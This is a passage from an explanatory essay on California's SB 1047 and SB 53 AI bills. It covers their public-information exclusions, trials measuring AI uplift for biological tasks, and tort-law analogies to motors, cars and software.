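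The committee called its own solution "imperfect" and gave two reasons. The first was that advanced AI would in effect inherit the internet's protections under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Under the June wording, the bill would not have covered a model that repeated a user's dangerous post. The second was that information found online might have come from another advanced AI. Under the same wording, one company's chatbot could have made a dangerous fact public, and every later company could then have relied on the exclusion.

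Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing and promised further work on the exemption, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists four more rounds of Assembly amendments after that hearing, on 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The final text no longer let a developer claim that information was publicly accessible because another covered model provided it. It left unclear whether a covered model's answer counted as publicly accessible once a website had copied it, since a lawyer could call either the website or the model the source.

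SB 1047 went through these versions of the test, and SB 53 later adopted another:

| Text | When a harm or risk fell outside the law | Alternatives that counted |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Causing the harm would not be significantly more difficult without a covered model | Anything except a covered model |
| SB 1047, early June 2024 | The same | Also covered models with a "limited duty exemption" |
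| SB 1047, committee version of June 2024 | The information was otherwise publicly accessible | Any public source |
| SB 1047, final text | An ordinary person could reasonably get the information | Any source except covered models and their derivatives |
| SB 53, 2025 | The information was publicly accessible in a substantially similar form | Any source except a foundation model |

### Search engines, teachers and tutors

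Readers of the final text debated online how much help a model could give before its developer became responsible. One supporter, who had asked a law professor about the tort terms, thought the model's contribution had to be strongly counterfactual, meaning the harm would not have happened without it. Advice that a terrorist could have found with a search engine would not count. Halving the cost of an attack probably wouldn't count either, because a determined terrorist would pay the full price. Cutting the cost a hundredfold probably would count, as would giving advice that every human expert had refused to give.

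None of those figures is in the bill, and the exclusion does not depend on cost. The supporter was mostly interpreting "materially enabled", which is a separate question. Under the exclusion, a court would have had to decide whether an ordinary person could reasonably have got the information elsewhere. If so, the bill would not have covered the harm, however much money the model had saved. If not, the state would still have had to show that the model's help was material, and the amount saved would have mattered there.

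Even there, the effect of halving the cost depends on the attacker's budget. Suppose an attack costs $10 million without the model and $5 million with it. A group with $20 million could attack either way, but a group with $6 million could attack only with the model, so the model's help to the poorer group was counterfactual in the supporter's sense. A developer assessing a model before release can't know which group will use it. The supporter's figures are a sensible guess about how many attackers a given saving would enable, but they don't follow from the statute.

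A critic in the same discussion objected to the common claim that the bill exempted public information, because it exempted only what an ordinary person could get. The critic argued that the ordinary person in tort cases seems to know little beyond facts such as that ice makes roads slippery. Much basic knowledge about computers might then not qualify. The supporter conceded that the exclusion might not apply if jargon had kept an ordinary person from finding the information and the model explained the jargon. A court, the supporter said, would then have to ask whether the harm would have happened anyway, perhaps because the attacker could cheaply have hired an unscrupulous expert. The critic correctly replied that this was a different position from claiming that public information was exempt. Supporters who made that broader claim were wrong about the final text.

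But the critic also confused what a person knows with what he can find out. Most people don't know the boiling point of ethanol, but almost anyone can look it up in a minute. Another participant made this point and added that freely available smaller models, which the bill did not cover, could already explain much of the existing literature to laymen. On that view, a covered model would almost have to do new intellectual work before its developer lost the exclusion. This was an overstatement in 2024, when smaller models made many mistakes on specialist questions, but the argument gets stronger as those models improve.

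The critic's main argument was a comparison with a science teacher on YouTube. The teacher makes very clear videos about bioengineering, and students who learn from them start companies. If one viewer uses the videos to help make a weapon and kills people, the teacher is not liable. If a model teaches students equally well and one of them does the same, its developer might be liable. The critic saw no reason to protect knowledge shared through a video but penalise the same knowledge when it comes from a model.

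The teacher's videos are themselves a public source, which weakens the comparison. Once they are online, an ordinary person can get a clear explanation of whatever they cover, and a model that repeats it falls within the exclusion. The developer is exposed to liability only where no such teacher has published. One participant therefore concluded that people should explain useful science in public so clearly that any ordinary person would understand it. This might have limited developers' liability, but for the most dangerous subjects it would have defeated the bill's purpose.

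The objection still applies only when the model is the first to explain something clearly. In that case, the bill would have treated a developer worse than a teacher who did the same thing, if the developer had also failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe had followed. Whether free speech law would have allowed that is a separate question, which courts have addressed in cases about books and instructions.

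A defender of the bill answered that a model is unlike a broadcaster. If the teacher had privately coached a viewer who went on to build a new biological weapon, investigators would want to see their messages and check whether the teacher was a conspirator. If the messages showed him helping with each difficult step, few people would defend him by pointing to the quality of his other lessons.

Unlike a video, which is the same for every viewer, a tutor can look at a student's failed attempt and explain what went wrong. A textbook may contain the general principle behind the tutor's answer but not the diagnosis, so individual coaching is more likely than a lecture to fall outside the exclusion. However, the clause did not distinguish between public lectures and private coaching, so coaching that added nothing to what an ordinary person could find would still have been exempt.

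The tutor comparison also assumes that the developer knows what the user intends. A human tutor becomes a conspirator by knowing the student's intentions and agreeing to help. A developer whose model answers millions of people usually knows nothing about any particular conversation, so its position is closer to that of an agency that supplies tutors. An agency is not a conspirator merely because one of its tutors helps a criminal, but it may be careless if it sends out tutors who will coach anyone in anything and never checks. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care concerned this kind of carelessness rather than conspiracy.

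### Smaller models as public sources

Only covered models and their derivatives were barred as sources, so any other model that the public could use counted, as did books and websites. A developer could have defended its covered model by showing that a free, smaller model gave the same answer. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the exclusion as limiting the bill to "marginal risks", which a court would have measured against what the smaller models already provided.

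That baseline would have risen over time. Until 2027, a newly trained model had to exceed both the computing threshold and the cost threshold to be covered. If *p* is the price of one operation, the amount of computing *C* had to satisfy

C > 10^26 and p × C > $100 million

At $1 per 10^18 operations, a model meets both conditions at the same point, because 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If the price halves, 10^26 operations cost $50 million, and a model needs more than 2 × 10^26 to be covered. If the price halves again, a model needs more than 4 × 10^26.

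thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, pointed out this effect in 2024. The post cites rough estimates of $70 million and $110 million by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which differed with the chips rented, and reports that he expected newer chips to cut the cost much further. It adds that better algorithms would make uncovered models stronger still, since developers would get more capability from the same computing. Because the state agency could not have lowered the $100 million minimum, it could not have brought cheap models into the bill however capable they became.

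The exclusion would therefore have widened each year without any amendment. Suppose that in 2026 only covered models could explain some dangerous procedure clearly to a layman, and that in 2028 a company released an uncovered model that could do it too. That company would have had no duties under the bill, because it had not developed a covered model. The larger companies would still have had duties regarding other dangers. But harm from this information would no longer have counted as critical harm, even if their own models supplied it, so nobody would have been responsible for it under SB 1047.

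A good argument for this result is that safeguards on an expensive model prevent little if an attacker can get the same help from a free one, and a developer should not be liable for harm it could not have stopped. The argument is less convincing when the attacker used the expensive model and would not have thought to look for the free one. The result also lets the least careful company in the market influence everyone else's responsibility, much as if a chemist could stop asking customers for identification once one shop in town had stopped.

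Several things would have slowed the widening of the exclusion. An uncovered model had to be accessible to the public, so a private research model would not have counted. The model also had to provide the information. If users could get past its refusals only with an elaborate trick, a court might have doubted that an ordinary person could reasonably get the information from it. A model trained abroad above the thresholds would still have been a covered model, even if California could not enforce the bill against its developer, so its answers would not have counted as public sources.

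A gap in the drafting might have had the opposite effect. The definition of "covered model derivative" listed copies fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million but below the computing threshold. Read literally, it omitted copies fine-tuned for less. On that reading, a person could have altered a published covered model for a few thousand dollars, and the copy would have counted as an independent public source because it was neither a covered model nor a derivative. A court would surely have resisted that reading, since it would have let a developer claim the exclusion by pointing to an altered copy of its own model.

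### SB 53's "substantially similar form"

SB 53, which requires companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, replaced the exclusion with a different one. According to Mayer Brown's (2025) summary of the enacted law, catastrophic risk does not include a risk from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this among the exemptions that legislators added to meet opponents' concerns.

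The wording no longer refers to an ordinary person and instead depends on the form of the information, which deals more directly with Calvin's example. Fifty obscure papers are not in substantially the same form as a synthesis of them, so the exclusion would not cover a model that produced the synthesis, whatever a layman could understand. The exclusion covers a model that repeats the YouTube teacher's explanation, but it may not cover one that explains the subject far more clearly than any public source.

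In another respect, the new wording is more generous to developers. Suppose a technical manual is on a public website, but only a specialist could find or follow it. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued that the manual was not reasonably accessible to an ordinary person. Under SB 53, the exclusion seems to cover a model that reproduces the manual, because the manual is public and the model gives it in the same form.

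SB 53 also stops smaller models from widening the exclusion. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, with no minimum amount of computing or cost. Most free chatbots meet that description, so a company cannot discount a risk because a smaller chatbot gives the same answer. It is still unclear what counts as the source of a web page that someone wrote with a chatbot's help. That matters less than it would have under SB 1047, because SB 53's exclusion affects what a company must assess and disclose, while SB 1047's would have affected what it had to prevent and pay for.

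### What trials have found about uplift

Both exclusions assume that someone can tell what a model adds to public sources. Researchers call this uplift, and they measure it by giving one group a model and another group only ordinary ways of finding information.

The best-known studies when the legislature voted in August 2024 had tested planning on paper. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had teams plan biological attacks with and without a language model, and expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. In an OpenAI study of 50 biology experts and 50 students, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by an average of 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Those models are long out of date, and a written plan is little evidence of whether its author could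 carry it out.

A randomized trial published in February 2026 went further by testing people in a laboratory. It assigned 153 novices either to use language models from mid-2025 or to rely on the internet without them, and measured how many completed a core sequence of biological tasks. About four people (5.2 percent) did so in the group with models and about five (6.6 percent) in the group without, a difference too small to suggest that working without a model helped.

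The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled them and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes effects from reducing success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The pooled analysis is also weaker evidence because it was not planned beforehand. The trial makes it unlikely that those models helped novices a great deal, but it does not show that they gave no help.

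Novices were the right people to test for SB 1047's purposes, since they resemble the bill's ordinary person more than trained biologists do. But the trial measured whether people could perform a task, while the exclusion concerned whether they could find information. A novice with excellent instructions may still fail for lack of lab practice. The low success rates in both groups suggest that information was not the only obstacle, which is more relevant to whether a model "materially enabled" a harm than to whether its answers were publicly accessible.

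The comparison group also differed slightly from the one the bill called for. SB 1047 counted models it didn't cover as public sources, so a trial that followed its wording would have let the comparison group use the internet and every smaller model available to the public. Any benefit measured against the internet alone could include help that those smaller models also give. SB 53 excludes foundation models from the comparison, so a group without any chatbot is the better baseline for that law.

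Developers have not waited for a conclusive trial before adding safeguards. Anthropic added stricter ones as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It did not claim to have shown that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, but it could not rule this out. The trial's results are consistent with that precaution because they do not rule out a moderate benefit, and they cannot settle the question for the more capable models released since.

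## Motors, engines and cars

Cars were an obvious comparison for opponents of SB 1047, because hardly anyone blames the maker of a sound car for what a drunk driver or a murderer does with it. Some opponents compared AI to a motor, others to the engine of a car that crashes, and others to a car used to kill someone. Tort law treats these situations differently, and a reply to one comparison may not work for another.

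### Ng's electric motor

The fullest version comes from Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, who wrote *Blenders Versus Bombs* after the Senate passed the bill in May 2024. An electric motor, he points out, can go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He calls the motor a technology and the finished products applications. Set out in steps, his argument is:

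1. A technology has many uses, and the good ones vastly outnumber the harmful ones.
2. Safety is a property of applications, so nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor.
3. Nobody knows how to build a motor that can't cause harm, or an AI model that other people can't adapt to harmful uses.
4. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small for most purposes, and society would lose its blenders and dialysis machines along with the bombs.
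5. AI models are like motors in these respects.

Ng concludes that legislators should regulate applications, and even ban some, but should not hold model builders liable for what other people do. He credits the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the claim about safety. He also notes that no known method stops people from removing a published model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and that users keep finding ways to trick closed models into giving harmful answers.

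Ng predicts that motor makers would shut down if they were liable whenever anyone used a motor harmfully. No draft of SB 1047 imposed such broad liability on AI developers. Even the early version he was criticizing did not require developers to provide a guarantee.

His claim about safety is harder to dismiss, because a model that writes persuasive emails is equally useful to a charity and a swindler, and testing the model won't show which of them will use it. But motors have safety properties of their own. A motor with poor insulation can give a fatal shock in a blender, a pump or a lathe, and its maker can find the fault by testing the motor, without knowing what it will be used in. A developer can likewise test whether a model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent. The result matters whatever the application, because so few people have an innocent use for such instructions.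 Code for attacking a power grid is a less clear case, since engineers who defend grids use it too.

Regulating applications works well for blenders because regulators can find a blender company, and the company has a reputation to lose. In the cases that SB 1047 addressed, a criminal turns the technology into a weapon and will not submit it for inspection. The state already bans the weapon, but the ban deters him only through the threat of punishment, which has little effect on someone who expects to die or lives abroad. Ng could answer that the same is true of motors, and that nobody makes motor companies screen their buyers. But a bomb maker can very easily replace one motor with another, whereas the bill covered only harms that a model had materially enabled.

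### What the maker of a part owes

The American tort rule for suppliers of components mostly favours Ng. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into another product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm. A company that sells sound motors from a catalogue is therefore not liable when a blender manufacturer fails to put a guard over the blades.

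California's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). The defendants had made pumps and valves for a warship, and the navy used them with asbestos materials from other companies. A sailor who had worked near the equipment died of a cancer that asbestos causes. The court held that a manufacturer isn't liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination of the two.

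The rule makes sense because the company that assembles the final product knows what it is for and can check the parts. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held that Buick could be liable for a car wheel with defective wooden spokes, even though another firm had made the wheel, because Buick could have found the defect by inspecting it. When a terrorist assembles the final product, no responsible company checks the parts. That is a reason to want the supplier to take more care, but courts have generally not adopted it.

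The rule also helps only companies that sell parts. A developer that trains a large model and offers it to the public as a chatbot has made both the motor and the blender. Ng's argument fits better when a developer supplies a model to other businesses, which build their own products with it and know their customers.

### Engines that contribute to accidents

In a July 2024 interview for Vox, Kelsey Piper raised the objection to Wiener that the bill would be like making engine makers liable for car accidents. Wiener replied that they already are. He said people can sue an engine's maker if the engine's design contributed to a collision, though they would have to prove negligence.

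Wiener was right that engine makers can be liable, and it is easier to hold them liable than he suggested. Someone injured by a defective design in California does not always have to prove negligence. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Wiener told Piper that strict liability was the rule for most products and that he had rejected it for AI. But his reply covers only accidents to which the engine contributed. If a driver hits a cyclist while reading a text message, the maker of an engine with no defect is not liable to the cyclist.

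In August 2024, Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047 for one of its sponsors, about suing an engine manufacturer after a car accidentally hits someone. Calvin called the comparison useful in some ways. He gave the example of an engine that would explode when a driver used the car in a certain way. If the manufacturer had reasonable alternatives to that design, he thought it would be liable even if the driver had misused the car.

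Courts took a similar view of crashes in the 1960s. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision in a Chevrolet Corvair drove the steering shaft back towards the driver's head. He claimed that the steering's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. General Motors argued that people do not buy cars to collide with things. The federal appeals court answered that collisions are a foreseeable part of ordinary driving, so a manufacturer must take reasonable care to design a car that doesn't add unreasonably to the danger. It did not require a car in which nobody could be hurt. Another appeals court had sided with the company on the same question in *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), but abandoned that position in 1977.

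*Larsen* is useful to the bill's supporters because the car's design did not cause the accident. The company could be liable for the additional injury that a better design would have prevented, even if someone else's bad driving caused the crash. Similarly, a developer does not start a terrorist's attack but may make it worse.

In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported the bill, hoped that its attention to safety protocols and internal investigations would help prevent situations like that of the Ford Pinto. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a Pinto stalled on a California freeway, another car hit it from behind and its fuel tank caught fire. The evidence showed that Ford had known from its own crash tests that the tank was vulnerable, and that changes costing about $15 a car would have made it much safer.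 A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A developer would most clearly have broken SB 1047's duty of care in the same way, by knowing of a danger and not adopting a cheap remedy.

A court can divide blame between a driver and a carmaker. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* describes a 2019 crash in Florida. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when his car went past a flashing red light and a stop sign at about 60 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, including about $42.5 million from Tesla, and punitive damages brought Tesla's total to $243 million. McGee's carelessness reduced Tesla's share of the compensation but did not excuse the company,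 though the case did not involve a driver who killed deliberately.

### Drivers who mean to kill

Supporters find comparisons to deliberate killing harder to answer. Opponents argued that a manufacturer may be liable if its car malfunctions and kills the driver, but that only the customer is responsible if he commits vehicular homicide. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, compared the bill to holding car manufacturers liable for every accident caused by a driver who had modified his car. Others imagined a manufacturer being punished because an owner had mounted a machine gun on his car.

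Opponents are right about the law of vehicular homicide. If a man deliberately drives a car with no defects into his neighbour, the neighbour's family has almost no case against the manufacturer. Calvin's example of an exploding engine doesn't help the family, because this car worked as its designers intended. Nor does *Larsen*, which dealt with designs that worsened the collisions that happen in ordinary driving.

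Opponents took this to mean that the crime itself ends the maker's responsibility. Often a simpler explanation is that the maker was not careless, because it could have done nothing useful to prevent the crime. Any car that can carry a family at 60 miles per hour can kill a pedestrian, and a dealer cannot tell which customers intend to kill someone. On this explanation, the maker might be responsible if a good precaution became available.

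California's cases on stolen vehicles offer some support for that view. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a car owner left her key in the ignition, and a thief took the car and injured a motorcyclist. The state's Supreme Court held that the owner had no duty to protect other road users from a thief's bad driving. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, it held that a contractor who left a bulldozer unlocked on a mesa overnight did owe a duty of care. Some drunken young men had started the bulldozer and could not stop it, and it rolled off the mesa and into a house. The court ruled this way partly because a runaway bulldozer is much more dangerous than a car.

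The court held that a duty to guard against a stranger's misconduct can depend on how dangerous the machine is. SB 1047's supporters wanted a similar rule for the largest AI models. But both cases concern owners, not manufacturers, and the young men did not mean to hurt anyone. An opponent can also reply that the contractor only had to lock one bulldozer, whereas a developer must anticipate how millions of users might misuse a model.

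Manufacturers can now also do a little about deliberate attacks. In December 2016 a terrorist drove a stolen lorry into a Christmas market in Berlin. German newspapers reported that the lorry's automatic brakes, installed to prevent ordinary collisions, stopped it after 70 or 80 metres. If such brakes became cheap and nearly universal, a lawyer for the victims of a later attack could at least argue that a lorry without them had a defective design. The manufacturer would still have a strong defence in the driver's intent, but could no longer say that nothing would have helped.

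### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

American courts have already faced a similar dispute. Many Hyundai and Kia cars from model years 2011 to 2022 lacked an engine immobilizer, a device that stops a car from starting unless its key transmits the right code. The law firm Dechert recounts that in late 2020, teenagers known as the "Kia Boyz" began posting videos that showed how to steal the cars, and that a wave of thefts and accidents followed. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2025), thieves used the cars in other crimes, some of which led to deaths.

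The cars were perfectly good for driving, and the thieves had no connection with the companies. Many people nonetheless sued Hyundai and Kia. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2023) describes three kinds of claim, which Judge James Selna handled together in a federal court in California:

- car owners sued as consumers;
- insurers that had paid for thefts sued to recover the money, by taking over their customers' claims;
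- cities sued for public nuisance, which means an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as safe streets.

Some cities also claimed negligence. The City of New York's *Complaint* (2023) argued that anti-theft devices had existed for more than a century and that the two companies had departed from an industry standard by leaving out immobilizers.

Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Face US Cities' Claims Cars Are Easy to Steal* (2023) reports that Hyundai and Kia asked Selna to dismiss the cities' claims, but in November 2023 he let the negligence and public nuisance claims go forward. According to the newspaper AFRO, he thought that "perhaps no other product impacts public safety" as much as the car. A manufacturer could therefore foresee, in his view, that its decisions about theft protection would affect how much of the burden fell on others. Styf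 (2024) reports that Selna later allowed an appeal on negligence under the law of New York, Ohio and Wisconsin, but refused to halt the case in the meantime.

The results then varied by state. On 10 June 2025 Selna ruled that Ohio law barred the negligence claims of Cincinnati, Cleveland and three other cities, according to *Hyundai and Kia Theft Lawsuits Aren't Over*. Ten days later a divided appeals court upheld his earlier refusal to dismiss the Ohio and Wisconsin claims. The majority found that the cities had adequately alleged negligence and a duty of ordinary care, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities’ Negligence Claims* (2025). The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because a complaint can adequately allege negligence and still fail if state law doesn't allow that kind of claim. The same appeals court dealt separately with New York's cities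 in *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai*, where it appears to have referred the question of duty to New York's highest court.

Settlements have resolved much of the rest. Selna gave preliminary approval to one with the car owners on 31 October 2023 (*Hyundai and Kia Motors Class Actions*, 2024). On 16 December 2025 the attorneys general of 35 states and the District of Columbia announced another. The companies must pay $9 million and fit immobilizers or equivalent technology to future cars, according to Kelley Drye's *AGs Settle Two Car Manufacturer Multistates at the End of 2025*. Columbia Gorge News reports that half of the money goes to car owners, with up to $4,500 for a car that was a total loss. The companies must also offer free metal protectors for the ignitions of older cars. The repairs account for most of the expense, and Dura (2025) reports in *Hyundai and Kia on the hook for $500 million-plus*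 that the whole settlement could cost more than $500 million.

That settlement brought the litigation closer to an end, but it did not establish that a car maker must pay for what thieves do. Selna and the appeals court considered only whether the cities could pursue their claims, and companies settle for many reasons. The litigation does show that a car maker sometimes has to answer in court for what criminals do with its cars. It also shows how much depends on the state where the victims live, which is an argument for deciding the question by statute, as SB 1047 tried to do.

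The case has limits as a precedent for AI. An immobilizer is cheap, nearly every competitor installed one, and its only purpose is to stop thieves. It would not stop an owner from driving his car into a crowd. Its closest equivalent in SB 1047 was the duty to protect a model against theft. A filter that makes a chatbot refuse some requests from paying customers is a different sort of precaution, more like a device that stops a car from being driven onto the pavement. In 2024 no industry standard for such filters was as well established as the immobilizer.

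### Whether liability drives makers out

Ng predicted that motor makers would shut down or cripple their products if they were held liable. Midha similarly wrote that no rational AI founder or academic would risk jail or financial ruin, and that developers would move elsewhere. The risk of jail came from the perjury provision, which legislators later removed. Moving would not have helped much, because the bill applied to anyone who did business in California, as Wiener told Piper. But a developer could still have decided not to release a model.

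Suppose a model creates $100 of value after the cost of building it. The developer keeps $20 as profit, and users get the other $80. The model also causes an average of $30 of harm to third parties. Society is $70 better off with the model, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10, so it would withdraw the model.

Suppose a precaution costs $5 and reduces the expected harm from $30 to $18. A reasonable developer would take it, because it prevents $12 of harm for $5. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing for the remaining $18 of harm and keeps $15 of its $20. If it skips the precaution, it owes $30 and loses $10. Under strict liability, it loses $3 even with the precaution ($20 − $5 − $18 = −$3).

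| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's result | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Releases the model without the precaution | +$20 | $70 |
| Negligence | Releases the model with the precaution | +$15 | $77 |
| Strict liability | Withdraws the model | $0 | $0 |

Ng's prediction is therefore correct for strict liability in this example, but wrong for negligence, which was closer to what SB 1047 imposed. In general, a developer that is liable for all harm stays in the market only if

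s × V > H + c

where V is the value the model creates, s the share of it that the developer captures, H the remaining harm and c the cost of precautions. With the precaution, H + c is $23, so the developer must capture more than 23 percent of the value.

A developer that now captures 20 percent could raise its prices. It needs only $3 more from users who are getting $80, and if its competitors face the same rule, they will have to charge more too. It would lose some customers, but probably not all. A company that publishes its model for free can't recover the cost this way, so liability of any kind threatens open-weight models more than paid ones.

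Light aircraft provide some evidence that what Ng described can happen. Cessna stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of product liability. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits over accidents in small planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production soon afterwards. Demand had also collapsed in the early 1980s, so liability was probably not the only reason for the shutdown. Car makers, however, have kept making cars for more than half a century since *Larsen*.

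The cost of complying with SB 1047 was probably too small to drive a developer out by itself. Calvin told Rodriguez that a single-digit percentage of training costs was a reasonable estimate. Calvin had an interest in giving a low figure, but even 9 percent of a $100 million training run is only $9 million.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Some of the bill's sympathizers wanted it to go much further. Gabriel Weil (2024), who teaches tort law at Touro University, argued in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that developers should pay for the harm their models cause even when nobody can prove a violation. He was writing in May about an early draft, but the final text's reasonable care standard would not have satisfied him either.

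He starts from the fact that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably safe. Under a negligence rule, a court compares a developer's conduct with known precautions. If even the best of these are inadequate, a developer can take them all, cause a catastrophe and owe nothing. It also has little reason to invent better ones, because a court can hardly blame it for failing to use something that didn't exist. If it had to pay for every harm, it would save money whenever it found a way to prevent one.

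Weil acknowledges that the best objection to strict liability is its effect on innovation. He answers that if a model does more good than harm, building it should be profitable even for a developer that pays for the harm. The model in the example above, which does $100 of good and $30 of harm, is worth having, but its developer profits only if it captures enough of the $100. Much of the value of a new technology goes to its users and to competitors who learn from it, so his answer has a serious gap, though developers could partly close it by charging higher prices.

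Another version of the example favours Weil. Suppose the model does $120 of harm and no precaution would reduce it, so society is $20 worse off with the model than without it. Under a negligence rule that looks only at safeguards, the developer has not been careless and continues to earn $20. Under strict liability it would lose $100 and withdraw the model, as it should. SB 1047 dealt with this problem differently. It banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and so treated withholding the model as one of the precautions. Weil's rule would have left that judgement to the developer, on financial grounds, instead of to the Attorney General.

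He finds a legal basis in the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which makes companies strictly liable for work such as blasting and crop dusting. The activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Driving is dangerous, but it is common, so drivers are usually liable only for negligence. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations is uncommon. The condition about care is harder to meet when a third party misuses the model, because someone who uses a model to attack a power grid is not taking reasonable care. The doctrine therefore fits a model that does damage on its own better than one that a criminal misuses.

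Weil also worried about harms larger than any company could pay for. If a developer is worth $2 billion and its model might cause $10 billion of damage, the last $8 billion makes no difference to its calculations, because it would already be bankrupt. He proposed larger punitive damages for violations that nearly cause catastrophe, and compulsory insurance with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Compulsory insurance is familiar from cars, though the law requires it of drivers and owners rather than manufacturers.

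### Uncertain standards

Critics agreed with Weil that nobody had settled how to make these models safe, but reached the opposite conclusion. In *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, Martin Casado, another partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told his colleague Sriram Krishnan that developers could not know in advance what the bill would hold them responsible for. Courts would have to decide what counted as best practice. He expected them to use Anthropic, which spends heavily on safety, as the standard, and smaller companies would then be liable for failing to match it. He also thought the ambiguity would discourage Meta from publishing its models. Like Ng, Casado preferred to regulate applications, such as deepfakes and child abuse material.

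Anthropic's proposal gave Casado some grounds for concern. Under it, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of "best practices or relevant standards" in a way that materially contributed to the harm, The Nation (2024) reports. The bill's final text was less demanding than Casado feared, because it made other developers' protocols one factor among several. Marcus, by contrast, found reasonable care "somewhat weak" and thought that companies worth billions would easily defeat it in court.

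The numbers used earlier show who would suffer most from an uncertain standard. Suppose a developer takes the $5 precaution, but there is a probability q that a court will wrongly call it careless and make it pay for the remaining $18 of harm. A developer that captures $20 can expect to keep

$20 − $5 − ($18 × q)

which is positive unless q is above 83 percent. Few courts are that unreliable. A developer that captures only $6, perhaps because it gives most of its work away, starts with $1 after the precaution, and a 6 percent chance of error is enough to drive it out. Casado's objection is therefore weak for a company that sells access to its model but considerable for one that publishes it.

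His objection also applies more to negligence than to Weil's proposal. Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide what best practice was, so the developer knows that it will pay for any harm its model causes. It still can't predict how much harm there will be, or whether a court will find that the model caused it. A developer might reasonably prefer negligence anyway, because it would then have some chance of paying nothing for harm its model caused.

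### From road accidents to catastrophes

Car makers have much clearer instructions about testing than SB 1047 would have given developers. Federal rules specify the speed of a crash test, the barrier and the dummies in the seats. The manufacturer certifies that its cars comply and doesn't need the government's permission to sell them. SB 1047 likewise required tests for named dangers and didn't require a licence, but it left each developer to design its own tests. Naming the dangers answers Ng's worry about having to foresee every use of a motor, but the lack of an agreed test supports Casado's complaint.

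Midha also used cars to criticize the bill's computing threshold. He compared the operations used in training to the steel used in making a car, which reveals little about what the car can do. Calvin compared the threshold to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which is also somewhat arbitrary but gives drivers a clear rule. Traffic law does regulate vehicles by weight, a measure much like the amount of steel. American drivers need a commercial licence for a vehicle rated above 26,000 pounds, although a careful truck driver is safer than a reckless driver in a small car. Weight is a crude measure of danger, but it is easy to check and heavy vehicles do more damage.

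The comparison with motors and cars is most convincing on the question of what the maker knows. A developer knows as little about a particular criminal as a car company knows about a particular murderer, and almost all of its customers mean no harm. Under SB 1047's duty of care, a developer that had done its tests and installed reasonable safeguards would have been in much the same legal position as the maker of a sound car under tort law. Opponents who said the bill punished makers merely because a customer committed a crime overlooked that standard.

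The comparisons with cars also left out how large a single loss could be. Road accidents kill about 40,000 Americans a year, more than many of the disasters that SB 1047 addressed, but one or two at a time. Insurers can calculate the risk from millions of earlier crashes, engineers can learn from each one, and a manufacturer can usually pay for its share. An AI developer might have no earlier catastrophe to learn from, and the first could cost more than the company is worth. That makes precautions before release more valuable than they are for a car, but leaves regulators and courts with much less evidence about which precautions work.

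## Word processors, calculators and web browsers

Some critics of SB 1047 compared AI models to other software, whose makers are almost never held liable for what customers do with it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and chief executive of the AI lab Answer.AI, made this comparison in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a comment he sent to the bill's authors in April 2024 in his own name, not the lab's. Howard calls a model general-purpose software, "much like a word processor, calculator, or web browser". He argues that its creator can't ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm, any more than a browser's developer can. If creators of such tools were liable for that harm, he says, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make them.

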